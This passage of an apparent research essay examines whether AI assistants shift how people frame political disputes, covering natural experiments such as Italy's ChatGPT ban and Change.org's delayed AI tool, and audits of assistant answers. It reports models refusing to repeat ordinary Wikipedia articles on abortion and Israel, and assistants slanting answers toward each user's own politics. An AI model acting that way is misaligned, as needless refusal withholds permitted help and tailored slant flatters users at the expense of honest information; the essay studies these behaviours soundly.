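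Wang and colleagues' way of sorting commenters could produce the same pattern without ChatGPT. They classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, which include the autumn of the comparison year. A commenter who is neutral in the long run but happened to average −0.01 that autumn would be classed as liberal, then drift back to 0 in the winter, an apparent move of 0.01 to the right. A year later, the same person averages 0 in both seasons. Subtracting the earlier change gives −0.01, as if ChatGPT had pushed the person left. Commenters classed as conservative would likewise appear to have been pushed right. Averages based on few comments are the noisiest, so this error should be largest among less active commenters, the group in which Wang and colleagues found most of the polarisation. They attribute it to heavier use of ChatGPT.

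The fall in hostility does not depend on how authors were sorted, but it could reflect the end of the midterm election campaign in November 2022, since there was no such campaign the year before. Moving the assumed release date three weeks earlier produced no polarisation, which gives some reassurance about the election but does not remove the sorting problem.

Even a sound estimate would cover only three months and could not show that anyone's beliefs had changed, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It would also reveal little about frames, because the score changes when people switch topics. For example, "gas prices" counts as a conservative phrase and "gun violence" as a liberal one.

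Comments by less active authors also became longer, and changes in length can invalidate this kind of study. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on another Reddit forum had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Three months later, Liu (2026) withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*. The software rated longer comments as more similar to one another, regardless of content. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking, which produced the apparent effect of ChatGPT.

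Liu exposed the error by replacing each comment with a random one of the same length. The resulting series had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. When he compared only comments of similar length, the estimated jump in similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.13 SD of the monthly scores, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48. He also tried more than 2,000 other dates, and the gap between right and left was larger at about 40% of them than at ChatGPT's release. Left-wing and right-wing comments had grown closer, but they had done so by 2022.

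### How far word counts bear on frames

A speaker's use of "delve" doesn't indicate how they frame a housing dispute. They can adopt the word and still see rent control as a question of fairness, or come to see it as a question of supply without using any new words. A speaker also loses nothing by choosing "mug" over "cup", whereas a tenant facing eviction has reasons to resist a frame that leaves eviction out.

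The podcast results show that something an assistant does by default can enter people's unassisted speech without anyone trying to persuade them, which makes framing drift more plausible. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the influence extends from language to perspective and reasoning. Yakura and colleagues consider it an open question whether ways of thinking spread through the same channel. Their method could help answer it if researchers counted frames instead of words.

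### The missing study

Such a study would start from a fixed list of issues and a dated archive of what assistants said about each. It could cover only the years in the archive, since researchers cannot recover answers that nobody saved, as Metaxa and Engler note. Researchers would score frames the way Yakura and colleagues scored words. If 90% of recorded answers about rent control mention supply, and 60% of podcast discussions before ChatGPT did, they would predict that later discussions will mention supply more often. They would register that prediction before looking at any later speech.

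Researchers would next find unscripted discussions of each issue and have coders who don't know the year apply a fixed codebook. The fairness frame is a poor control for the supply frame, because speakers who spend more time on one have less for the other. A better control would combine frames, drawn from other issues, that assistants mention about as often as people did before 2022. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with false release dates and check that longer discussions don't explain the result.

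The number of issues studied would limit the study's precision. Suppose speakers use the favoured frame in 30% of discussions, and coders read 1,000 discussions of each issue from before ChatGPT's release and 1,000 from after it. Suppose also that news and events move each frame's share up or down by about five points for reasons unrelated to assistants. With 40 issues, the study would usually detect an average shift of 2.4 percentage points, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 230 issues, and reading more discussions of the same 40 would barely help.

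A rise could still come from new guests rather than from people who changed how they talk. Anderson and colleagues suggest following individual speakers over time and recording their use of AI. Podcast hosts would suit this well because many have talked for hours every month since before 2022. Researchers could also ask them which assistants they use and for what.

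## Bans and staggered releases of AI tools since 2023

The podcast studies had no unexposed places for comparison. Occasionally, however, a regulator has banned an AI tool in one country, or a company has released one later in some countries than in others. These gaps allow comparisons between places, as in the studies of Fox News and the Chinese textbooks, but they have lasted weeks or months rather than years.

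### Italy without ChatGPT

ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority (GPDP) ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. A notice of 12 April, GPDP's *ChatGPT* (2023), gave OpenAI until the end of the month to be more open about its use of data, respect people's rights over it and establish a legal basis for training on it. OpenAI agreed to changes, and the authority lifted the ban on 28 April, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

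Several studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban look at programmers, because the code-sharing site GitHub timestamps their activity in public projects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Their total activity did not clearly change, and neither did the output of Italian programmers who listed no organisation.

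A year later, the same researchers replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers and four working days on either side of the ban. This time they found no overall fall in output. During the ban, the share of less experienced programmers who produced something on a given day rose by about two percentage points from 23%. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) objected that four days is too short to measure software development. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban.

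Researchers studying one ban on one website have estimated a large fall, no fall and a modest fall, depending on whom they studied, what they counted and for how long. Researchers looking for changes in framing would face the same choices with much less precise data.

Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. On its first working day, searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points on Google's 100-point index, relative to a synthetic control. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that about 9% more people than expected used hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, over the first working week. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, another AI tool. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that workarounds probably had little effect on their results, but workarounds matter more when the effect being measured is tiny.

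If ChatGPT moved every user's framing by 0.05 SD a year, Italy's four-week ban would have left Italians about 0.004 SD behind the French. Even if everyone in both countries used ChatGPT and nobody got around the ban, a survey would need about a million people in each country to detect that gap. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so little drift could have built up beforehand, and the ban would not have reversed any drift that was permanent.

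A short ban is better suited to measuring temporary effects. If people's framing depends mainly on what an assistant told them in the past week, most of the effect should disappear within a month of losing access and return when access is restored. A new ban would be worth surveying to test this, since assistants have many more daily users than in 2023. The existing studies of Italy's ban cannot help because they measured outcomes such as code and share prices, not framing. For example, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% relative to those of other Italian firms.

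### Eleven weeks on Change.org

A delayed release on the petition website Change.org came closer to an experiment on public argument. In 2023 the site added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had it from 2 October, but Australians did not get it until late December. Employees attributed the delay to internal logistics. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the eleven full weeks in between.

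The dataset contains 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. The main comparison covers 361,635 petitions in English from the four countries, of which only 20,243 are Australian. The analysis excludes April to September 2023, when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users in the three countries that got it early.

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
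| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (49%) |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.240 | +0.056 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points |
| Petitions with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points |

The petitions seemed to improve after the launch. Graduate students who rated a sample of 417 gave the later ones 3.4 out of 5 for writing quality, compared with 2.7 for the earlier ones, and found them more persuasive. But the later petitions attracted no more support. An influx of weaker writers probably does not explain this, because the number of people starting petitions did not change. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers may have felt less attached to their petitions and promoted them less.

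Many Australians evidently used other AI assistants during the gap, so the study estimates what a built-in tool added to existing AI use. In the gap's last week, a classifier labelled 28% of petitions in Australia as AI-written, compared with 68% in the early countries. Some of these were false positives, since the classifier also flagged about 9% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

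Corpus and colleagues measured the rise in similarity with software that scored how alike each pair of petitions was. Liu's experience with Reddit shows that such software can rate longer texts as more alike, whatever their topic. Since petitions had become 50% longer, researchers should repeat the comparison among petitions of equal length.

The change in style is otherwise well supported. The four countries had been moving in parallel, and a test using a false launch date in October 2022 found no effect. The results held when the United States was excluded, when each early country was compared separately with Australia, and when a synthetic control added New Zealand and India. Most convincingly, Australian petitions changed in the same way once Australians got the tool.

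Individual writers also changed how they wrote. Corpus and colleagues studied 4,611 people who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. Among those who gained access to the tool between petitions, the second petition was 39% longer than the first, compared with 6% longer among those who had the tool for neither. The evidence that the tool hurt these people's chances of success is weaker than Corpus and colleagues suggest. The odds of getting a comment were 25% lower on the second petition for writers who gained the tool and about 18% lower for those who never had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

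### What four countries can prove

The main comparison included only four countries, only one of which went without the tool, and collecting more petitions would not change that. The main margins of error allow for shocks that hit every country in the same month, but not fully for events in a single country. When Corpus and colleagues grouped the errors by country instead, the 95% interval for the increase in length widened from 47–60 words to 39–68, and the fall in signatures was no longer statistically significant. The interval for reading level became narrower, a sign that this calculation is unreliable with so few countries.

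If the tool had no effect and one of the four countries happened to diverge from the others, that country would be Australia one time in four. A test based only on which country diverged therefore cannot produce a p-value below 0.25, whereas the similar test for "delve" could produce one as low as 1 in 101.

This hardly matters for length, because it is hard to think of anything else that would have lengthened petitions by half in three countries and then done the same in Australia in December. It would matter for a subtle change in framing. For example, Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body to Parliament on 14 October 2023, and the campaign could easily have changed how they framed political demands during those same weeks.

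### Recoding the petitions for frames

Corpus and colleagues did not measure how the petitions framed their causes or what the writers thought, but one of their findings suggests a frame to look for. Before the tool arrived, "stop" and "let" were among the common verbs in petition titles, and fewer than 1% of titles contained "implement". The share containing "implement" rose to 4–5% in October 2023 in the countries that got the tool early, and around December in Australia.

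The change in verbs is only a hint that people who would once have voiced a grievance were now proposing a policy. A tenant writing alone might title a petition "Stop the rent rises on Mill Street", while the tool might suggest "Implement fair rent policies in our city". But "implement" can also be a formal way to say "bring in", and many of the older verbs stayed about as common as before.

Other researchers could test the idea on the same data. Corpus and colleagues have published the petitions' identification numbers, which can be used to find any text still online, and published academics can ask them for the full set. Coders who don't know the country or date would record the harm described in each petition, who is blamed and what is requested, then classify the petition as mainly a grievance or mainly a policy proposal. They should code titles and main texts separately, because a title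 may become more formal while the complaint below it stays the same. If the share of proposals rose from 30% to 42% in the early countries and from 31% to 34% in Australia, the estimated effect would be nine percentage points.

A much smaller effect would be hard to detect. With roughly 2,200 Australian petitions from the eleven weeks, the study could detect effects of about three percentage points at best. If local events also move each country's share of proposals by about two points, that threshold rises to about seven. The share of titles containing "implement" rose by only about four points. Even if every additional title with the word reflected a grievance recast as a proposal, the study would probably miss the shift unless petitions without the word had changed too.

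Even a clear result would describe only the texts. To learn about the writers, researchers would need the short descriptions that people typed into the tool, which only the company could supply. If people type grievances and publish proposals, the tool is reframing them. The writers may have changed as well if, over several years, they start typing descriptions that resemble proposals. Interviews could then establish whether they see the dispute differently.

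### Other gaps that researchers could use

Google released AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, country by country. Americans got them in May 2024. The trade site PPC Land dates the first foreign releases to August 2024, and Search Engine Land's *Google expands AI Overviews to over 100 countries* lists Britain, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil among the countries that had them before the large expansion that October. Budaraju's *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe* (2025) announced their release in Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland and several neighbouring countries in March 2025. The Middle East and North Africa got them in May 2025, according to Google's *Bringing AI Overviews to MENA, and in Arabic globally* (2025).

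| Source of variation | Length of gap | Who went without | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, first foreign releases | 3 months | Britain, India, Japan and others | Wikipedia traffic, national polls |
| AI Overviews in the EU | 10 months | Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland and others | The same, and Eurobarometer surveys |
| AI Overviews in the Middle East and North Africa | 12 months | The whole region | Wikipedia traffic, fewer regular surveys |
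| AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search | About 5 months | Many European countries | Eurobarometer surveys |
| School programmes, such as Estonia's | About a year | Pupils in later phases | School records; new surveys needed |
| Outages | Hours | Users of one assistant | Time-stamped posts |
| Sudden model changes | None in access | Users of other assistants | Public texts, such as petitions |

These surveys mostly record people's positions on issues or how important they consider them. None regularly asks people to explain in their own words what a dispute is about, so researchers would have to rely on news, speeches or online discussions to measure frames.

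*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used the staggered release of AI Overviews to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the German and French versions of the same articles. After the American release, visits from search engines to the English versions fell by about 5% relative to the others. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole fall, their visits dropped by 12% to 14%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15% for English Wikipedia articles, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Either figure would mean that the release changed what people read, which a study of framing would have to establish first.

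Using more countries would give a more precise estimate than on Change.org. If events move each country's answers by two points, comparing the seven countries named as early adopters with eight that got AI Overviews in March 2025 could detect an effect of about three points. But a drift of 0.05 SD a year would move answers to an evenly split question by only about two points in ten months, even if everybody reads the summaries. India and Ireland are also unlikely to have followed parallel trends on housing or other issues.

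School programmes could offer longer gaps between one group's access and the next. Estonia planned to give AI assistants to about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils from September 2025 and to reach vocational schools a year later. Vocational pupils differ from the others in ways that could affect how their views develop, so researchers would need several surveys of both groups from before the rollout.

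Outages could show how much public text AI assistants are writing, though they are far too short to reveal slow changes in framing. If forum posts become less polished during the hours when an assistant is down, people were probably pasting in its answers. Model changes can also show how much assistants contribute. In mid-2024 Change.org briefly switched its AI tool to another language model, and petitions became noticeably shorter in countries that had the tool. If a way of framing an issue disappeared from petitions during the switch and returned afterwards, it would have come from the tool rather than the writers.

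### Why the gaps are closing

Google launched AI Overviews in Germany ten months after the United States. By May 2025, they were available in more than 200 countries and territories (Budaraju, *AI Overviews are now available in over 200 countries and territories*, 2025). AI Mode opened to everyone in the United States that month and was as widely available by October (Budaraju, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*, 2025). Such short delays leave little time for views to diverge between countries that got the tools early and those that got them later.

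People waiting for one product can also now use other AI tools, as the Australian petitions showed. Companies increasingly make AI the default. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could not start a petition without the AI tool. As of 2024, ChatGPT was still inaccessible in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but these countries are poor comparisons for countries with a free press because their governments control the media.

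When AI tools are available everywhere, researchers can compare activities that are more and less exposed to them. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares university courses in which ChatGPT could easily do the students' work with courses in which it could not, before and after its release. A study of framing could compare professions in the same way. However, lawyers and plumbers might have come to frame issues differently even without AI, and the comparison would miss any change common to both.

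### Randomising the order of a release

Companies and governments could deliberately create better gaps in access by allocating scarce tools by lottery, which is also a fair way to share them. In the early months of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside office software, firms could buy only a small number of licences. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month experiment in which 66 large firms used a lottery to give half of 7,137 workers access. The median worker had only one close colleague with the tool, which limited spillover. Microsoft's logs covered emails, documents and meetings, but researchers could have used the same lottery to survey how workers framed issues.

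To measure effects on a whole population, it would be better to randomise places than individuals, because neighbours talk to one another. A company could choose 200 cities, pair those with similar politics and similar earlier answers about rents, and toss a coin to decide which city in each pair gets a new assistant two years earlier. If cities' answers changed as unevenly as votes did in the Fox News study, interviewing 300 residents per city before and after would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 percentage points. Interviewing 1,000 per city would reduce the detectable difference only to about 1.8 points, though close pairing would lower both figures.

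Residents' existing use of other assistants would dilute the effect. If the new product raised the share of residents using any assistant from 50% to 70%, a five-point shift among the new users would move the city's average by only one point.

A company could largely avoid this problem by randomising an update instead of access, so that nobody would lose an assistant. Companies change their models often, and users seldom choose when. If a new version presents disputes differently, the company could release it a year early in a random half of its regions and save answers from both versions. The comparison would measure the effect of the differences between the versions, so it could miss the effect of any frame they share.

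A government introducing AI assistants in schools could draw lots to decide which schools get them first. If it can equip 100 schools a year, it could randomly assign 300 schools to start in one of three years and survey pupils in all of them from the beginning. The last 100 schools would start two years after the first 100. Pupils there could still use assistants at home, so the surveys would have to ask about that. Independent researchers should run the lottery, because officials might otherwise give the first places to the schools most eager to use AI, where pupils' views might already be changing differently than in other schools.

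## Recording what assistants tell people, 2025 and 2026

A randomised release would show whether people with an assistant come to frame disputes differently, but researchers would also need to know what the assistant told people. Suppose that after two years, residents of the cities that got it early see rents the same way as everyone else. They may have resisted the assistant's frame, or the assistant may have favoured no frame, or it may have stressed supply in the first year and evictions in the second. If residents did shift towards supply, a sceptic could ask whether the assistant had ever stressed it. Surveys measure how often people use an assistant poorly, and even accurate figures would not settle either question.

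Earlier researchers could usually consult the original material. Djourelova compared newspaper articles with the AP stories they had copied, and Cantoni and colleagues read the old and new Chinese textbooks. Nobody routinely keeps a comparable record of assistants' answers for outsiders to consult.

### Why past answers are lost

Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers should ask assistants the same questions every day or week and keep the answers, because one-off audits are no longer enough. One reason they give is that answers change even when the company has not announced a new model. Every answer is partly random, search results change, and companies do not always disclose changes to the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's question.

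Many answers also disappear when the user closes the page, including Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's answers to people who have not logged in. The product around a model affects answers too, because filters may alter a question or block a reply, and a phone may run a smaller model than a data centre does. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of its users in 2024, and most of its competitors followed, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

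An old model, if the company still offers it, recovers only part of what people saw, because it lacks the hidden instructions, search results and memories of the time. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, also proves that outputs alone can't show whether a slant comes from the model or from the software around it, since either could produce the same answers. This is a serious problem for correcting the slant, but it matters less for measuring exposure, provided that researchers record the finished product and not just the model inside it.

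### AI Watchman

Metaxa helped build AI Watchman, one of the first monitoring systems, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They chose 421 social topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles about them. The system instructs a language model to repeat each article and records whether the model refuses. In 2025 it tested the models every two weeks, because a round took about ten days. Metaxa and Engler, however, describe weekly queries.

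Refusals were rare overall, ranging from 1.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 3.9% for its older GPT-4.1, but the rates for some topics changed abruptly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20% while Texas legislators were debating a bill against abortion medication. It returned to its earlier level a week later. OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion, and the timing alone cannot show that the rise was related to the debate.

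The abortion figure rests on only two articles, each sent once per round, so Dai and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-4.1, whose refusals had also risen. The model failed to repeat the main abortion article in any of 100 attempts, and never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers. But it refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although that article had passed the regular test. With one attempt per round, a model that refuses three times in four will still appear to comply a quarter of the time. The extra tests came after the rise, so nobody knows how many of 100 attempts would have failed in August.

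Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which is enough to establish what an assistant usually does but not to detect a small change in emphasis. If an assistant puts supply first in about half its answers to a question about rents, researchers who ask the question 20 times in each of two weeks would usually detect a change only if it was at least about 44 percentage points. To detect a change of five points, they would need about 1,600 answers in each period, for example 20 answers to each of 80 differently worded questions. Covering 50 issues and five assistants would take 400,000 answers per round, which helps explain why Metaxa and Engler call cost the most immediate barrier.

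To monitor framing, researchers would also need to ask assistants open questions, like those put to survey respondents. Testing whether a model will repeat a Wikipedia article reveals little about which considerations appear in its answer when a tenant asks about a rent cap. Researchers would need to save every answer in full, along with its date, product, location and settings.

### Answers that depend on the user

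An archive of answers to anonymous accounts does not show how assistants personalise their answers. To measure this personalisation, researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results.

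Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that used their ChatGPT accounts to ask about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news. It asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without information on whether memory had been on.

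Two answers with memory off will differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers used the repeats to separate this variation from personalisation. They measured how much more an answer with memory differed from one without. The extra difference was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the participant's own side. Any error in the judges' idea of the political middle would largely cancel out, because they applied the same idea to both kinds of answer.

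Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The judges also found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and Princeton CITP concludes that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. Emphasis is central to Entman's definition of a frame, so this audit comes closer to recording framing than most do. Users may not notice the slant. In the *Tailored to you* (2026) experiment, people found a chatbot's responses equally appropriate whether or not it personalised them.

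The 0.10 SD refers to the spread of ratings across answers, and the audit did not measure changes in users' opinions. The figure may understate total personalisation, because a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off. But the questions were about elections, where people's party may matter more than it does in a letter to a landlord.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that their positions moved with the user's terminology, premises and stated ideology. How much a model mirrors its users can change from one release to the next. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how two versions of xAI's Grok answered simulated users who asked about abortion. In February 2026, the average stance score was 9.24 in answers to strongly liberal users and 1.90 in answers to moderate conservatives.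 By July the scores were 4.41 and 3.58. Grok avoided taking a position in most conversations, so these averages rest on only 20 to 50 answers each, but a gap that shrinks from 7.3 points to 0.8 is hard to attribute to chance. Monitoring should therefore include the same simulated users in every round.

### Drift that leaves the average unchanged

If assistants slant their answers towards what each user already believes, they could polarise a population without moving its average. Suppose supporters of a rent cap average 4 on the fairness–supply scale and an equal number of opponents average 6. After some years of slightly different answers, supporters who use assistants average 3.7 and opponents who use them average 6.3. The overall average is still 5, and comparing the averages of users and non-users would show no effect.

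To detect supporters and opponents shifting in opposite directions, researchers would estimate the effect of assistants separately for each group, then subtract one estimate from the other. Splitting the sample doubles the standard error, but opposite shifts also double the difference. Detecting opposite shifts of 0.1 SD therefore takes about 1,600 users and 1,600 non-users, the same as for a 0.1 SD shift in one direction. As with ratings of bias, researchers should group people by the position they held beforehand.

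Polarisation and convergence could also happen together. The Princeton results show a small difference between two versions of an answer, and most of the content may be the same in both. Supporters and opponents of a rent cap could move further apart on its merits while both forget about allowances for poorer tenants.

### What assistants write by default

Audits of default output can suggest which way people's views might move. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. Each model carried out 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, on each of 107 issues. Nearly all the issues were policy proposals, most of them from questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea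 and one that called it a bad idea, and the models produced 148,302 texts in total.

Another AI model then classified each text by type. The table shows how many of the 107 issues had at least half their responses to neutral prompts fall into one type.

| Model | One-sided support | Support with caveats | Neutral or mixed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
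| Claude | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

No model mostly opposed any proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading this as political support, because the proposals point in different political directions. For example, on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), the models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. The models tended to write in favour of whatever the user named. When a prompt specified a side, every model took that side in at least 83% of texts on average. Writing tools that do this would mainly strengthen the ideas people bring to them, which again could increase differences more than it moves the average.

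Grok was the main exception. It wrote against the third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly in favour of repeal (1.92), and it wrote more favourably than the others about strict policies on migration and crime. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles.

The Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The measure would also place a model that was neutral on every proposal closest to whichever party had the mildest positions, because the questionnaires coded parties as −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal.

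The audit has limits as a measure of exposure. The researchers gave each prompt once, through a service for programmers, and had not finished checking the AI classifications against human ones. They also did not test assistants that had access to the user's history, as Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) notes. Most importantly, they measured positions rather than frames. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a text in favour of harsher sentences could emphasise victims, public order, state authority or inequality. All four would count as support, so researchers would have to recode the texts to learn which frames the models use most.

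### A preference for existing policies

In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo found a more consistent tendency, toward the status quo. They gave six chatbots policy dilemmas in which the same plan was either new or already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it already existed and the staffer asked about repealing it.

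The policy experiment used 24 scenarios, with trade-offs from 1% to 100%, and produced 28,800 responses. The chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers. The tendency to favor existing plans did not clearly extend to recipes or home heating. It was most obvious in policymaking, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

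If people adopted this habit, support for rent caps would rise in cities that have them and fall in cities that don't. A national poll might show no change, so researchers should group cities by their current policy before comparing users with non-users.

Many people also prefer what already exists, sometimes for good reasons, so whether chatbots would shift their views at all depends on how the two biases compare. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study of moral dilemmas in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This is only a hint, because the study compared acting with not acting, rather than changing a policy with keeping it.

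There is less evidence about frames themselves. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a study of earlier chatbots, whose answers emphasised what governments should do about climate change and said less about businesses, investors and social justice. Answers like these affect who seems responsible for a problem, even if the user remains just as concerned about it. Newer models may answer differently, so the study is more useful as a template for new studies than as a prediction of what those models will say.

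### What developers mean by neutrality

Companies decide much of this deliberately. Metaxa and Engler describe how their stated aims differ:

| Company | Stated aim or approach |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Political even-handedness", which it checks with a published automated test |
| OpenAI | No political bias in any direction, mainly through "objectivity" |
| Meta | Models that can understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue |
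| Google | Limits on Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and more recently a "both sides" approach |

Elon Musk has said that he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views, according to Moa Johansson, one of the researchers on the Swedish audit.

Each company could reasonably describe its approach as neutral, but these aims could lead to different answers about a rent cap. An assistant that aims for objectivity might lead with measured effects on the housing supply and give less space to fairness, which is harder to measure. One that presents both sides might give the tenants' case and the landlords' case but leave out people still looking for a home. An assistant that declines to answer does not change the user's frame, but it provides no information.

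Bruinsma and colleagues note that neutrality has competing definitions and that removing all political judgement is not feasible. Metaxa and Engler also question whether neutrality is always desirable, citing research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean left. A monitor should therefore not score answers against a single definition of neutrality. It can record which considerations, options and groups each answer includes, and leave readers to judge whether the selection is fair. If a company changes its definition, the archive will also show whether its answers changed and on what date, which is information that a study modelled on the AP ban would need.

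### Records from the user's side

Scheduled queries show how assistants answer standard questions, but exposure also depends on what people ask. Zu found that Americans' political conversations with chatbots became more opinionated, emotional and extreme after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, and found no similar change elsewhere. If twice as many people ask an assistant about rents during an election, twice as many see its framing of the issue, even if its answers stay the same. Researchers therefore need records of real use to measure exposure.

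| Record | What it shows | Who controls it | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled queries | Answers to fixed questions | Researchers | What people ask, and most personalisation | Almost none |
| Donated histories | Past questions and answers | Users, then researchers | Search summaries and logged-out use | Very high if researchers keep the text |
| Browser extensions | Answers in users' own accounts | Users and researchers | Use in phone apps | High, and depends on what the software collects |
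| Provider logs | Nearly all use of one product | The company | Other companies' products | Very high, often without specific consent to research |

Donated histories can reach back to a user's first conversation, so they come closest to a record of what assistants told people in the past. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users donated 138,231 conversations, an average of about 460 each, with ChatGPT's answers and the model that wrote each one. If 3.9% were political, as in the public conversations that Zu studied, the average user would have had about 18 political conversations across all topics. Estimating what people read about a single topic such as rents would take far more donors, or a search through their practical requests as well.

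Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used donated chat histories in *LLMs as Oracles* to study how people hand over personal judgements to AI. Their 52 American participants had sent 140,834 messages to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. An AI model sorted the messages by whether people wanted a verdict, such as whether a manager had been unfair, or help in reaching their own. Among messages about personal judgements, the share in which people sought a verdict, a decision or a ready-made text rose fairly steadily. People who ask for a verdict probably leave more of the framing to the assistant, though the study did not measure framing.

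Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they gave AI most often. Making decisions for them was the most common role in the records but ranked fourth in their own accounts, so a survey that asked people how they use assistants would have missed how common it was.

To protect participants, Cheng and colleagues had their tool label the messages and return only the labels, which participants then shared. The researchers' file contained no conversations, so nobody can later search it for a supply frame or check what the assistant replied. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to collect no more than their question requires. In a study of framing, a tool on the user's own computer could apply a fixed codebook to the assistant's answers and return dated codes. The researchers would have to settle the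 codebook beforehand, and would need some volunteers to share full text so that people could check the coding.

Removing names is not enough to make full histories safe. The exports for *Bowling with ChatGPT* included phone numbers and email addresses, which are easy to delete, but *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that the remaining details of someone's life can still identify them. Stronger protection can destroy the evidence of how people frame an issue. *RealCompanion* (2026), a collection of conversations from a companion app, contains only rewritten messages, which keep the original meaning but not the original words. Such rewriting might turn "they're throwing us out" into "the tenancy is ending", which frames the event differently.

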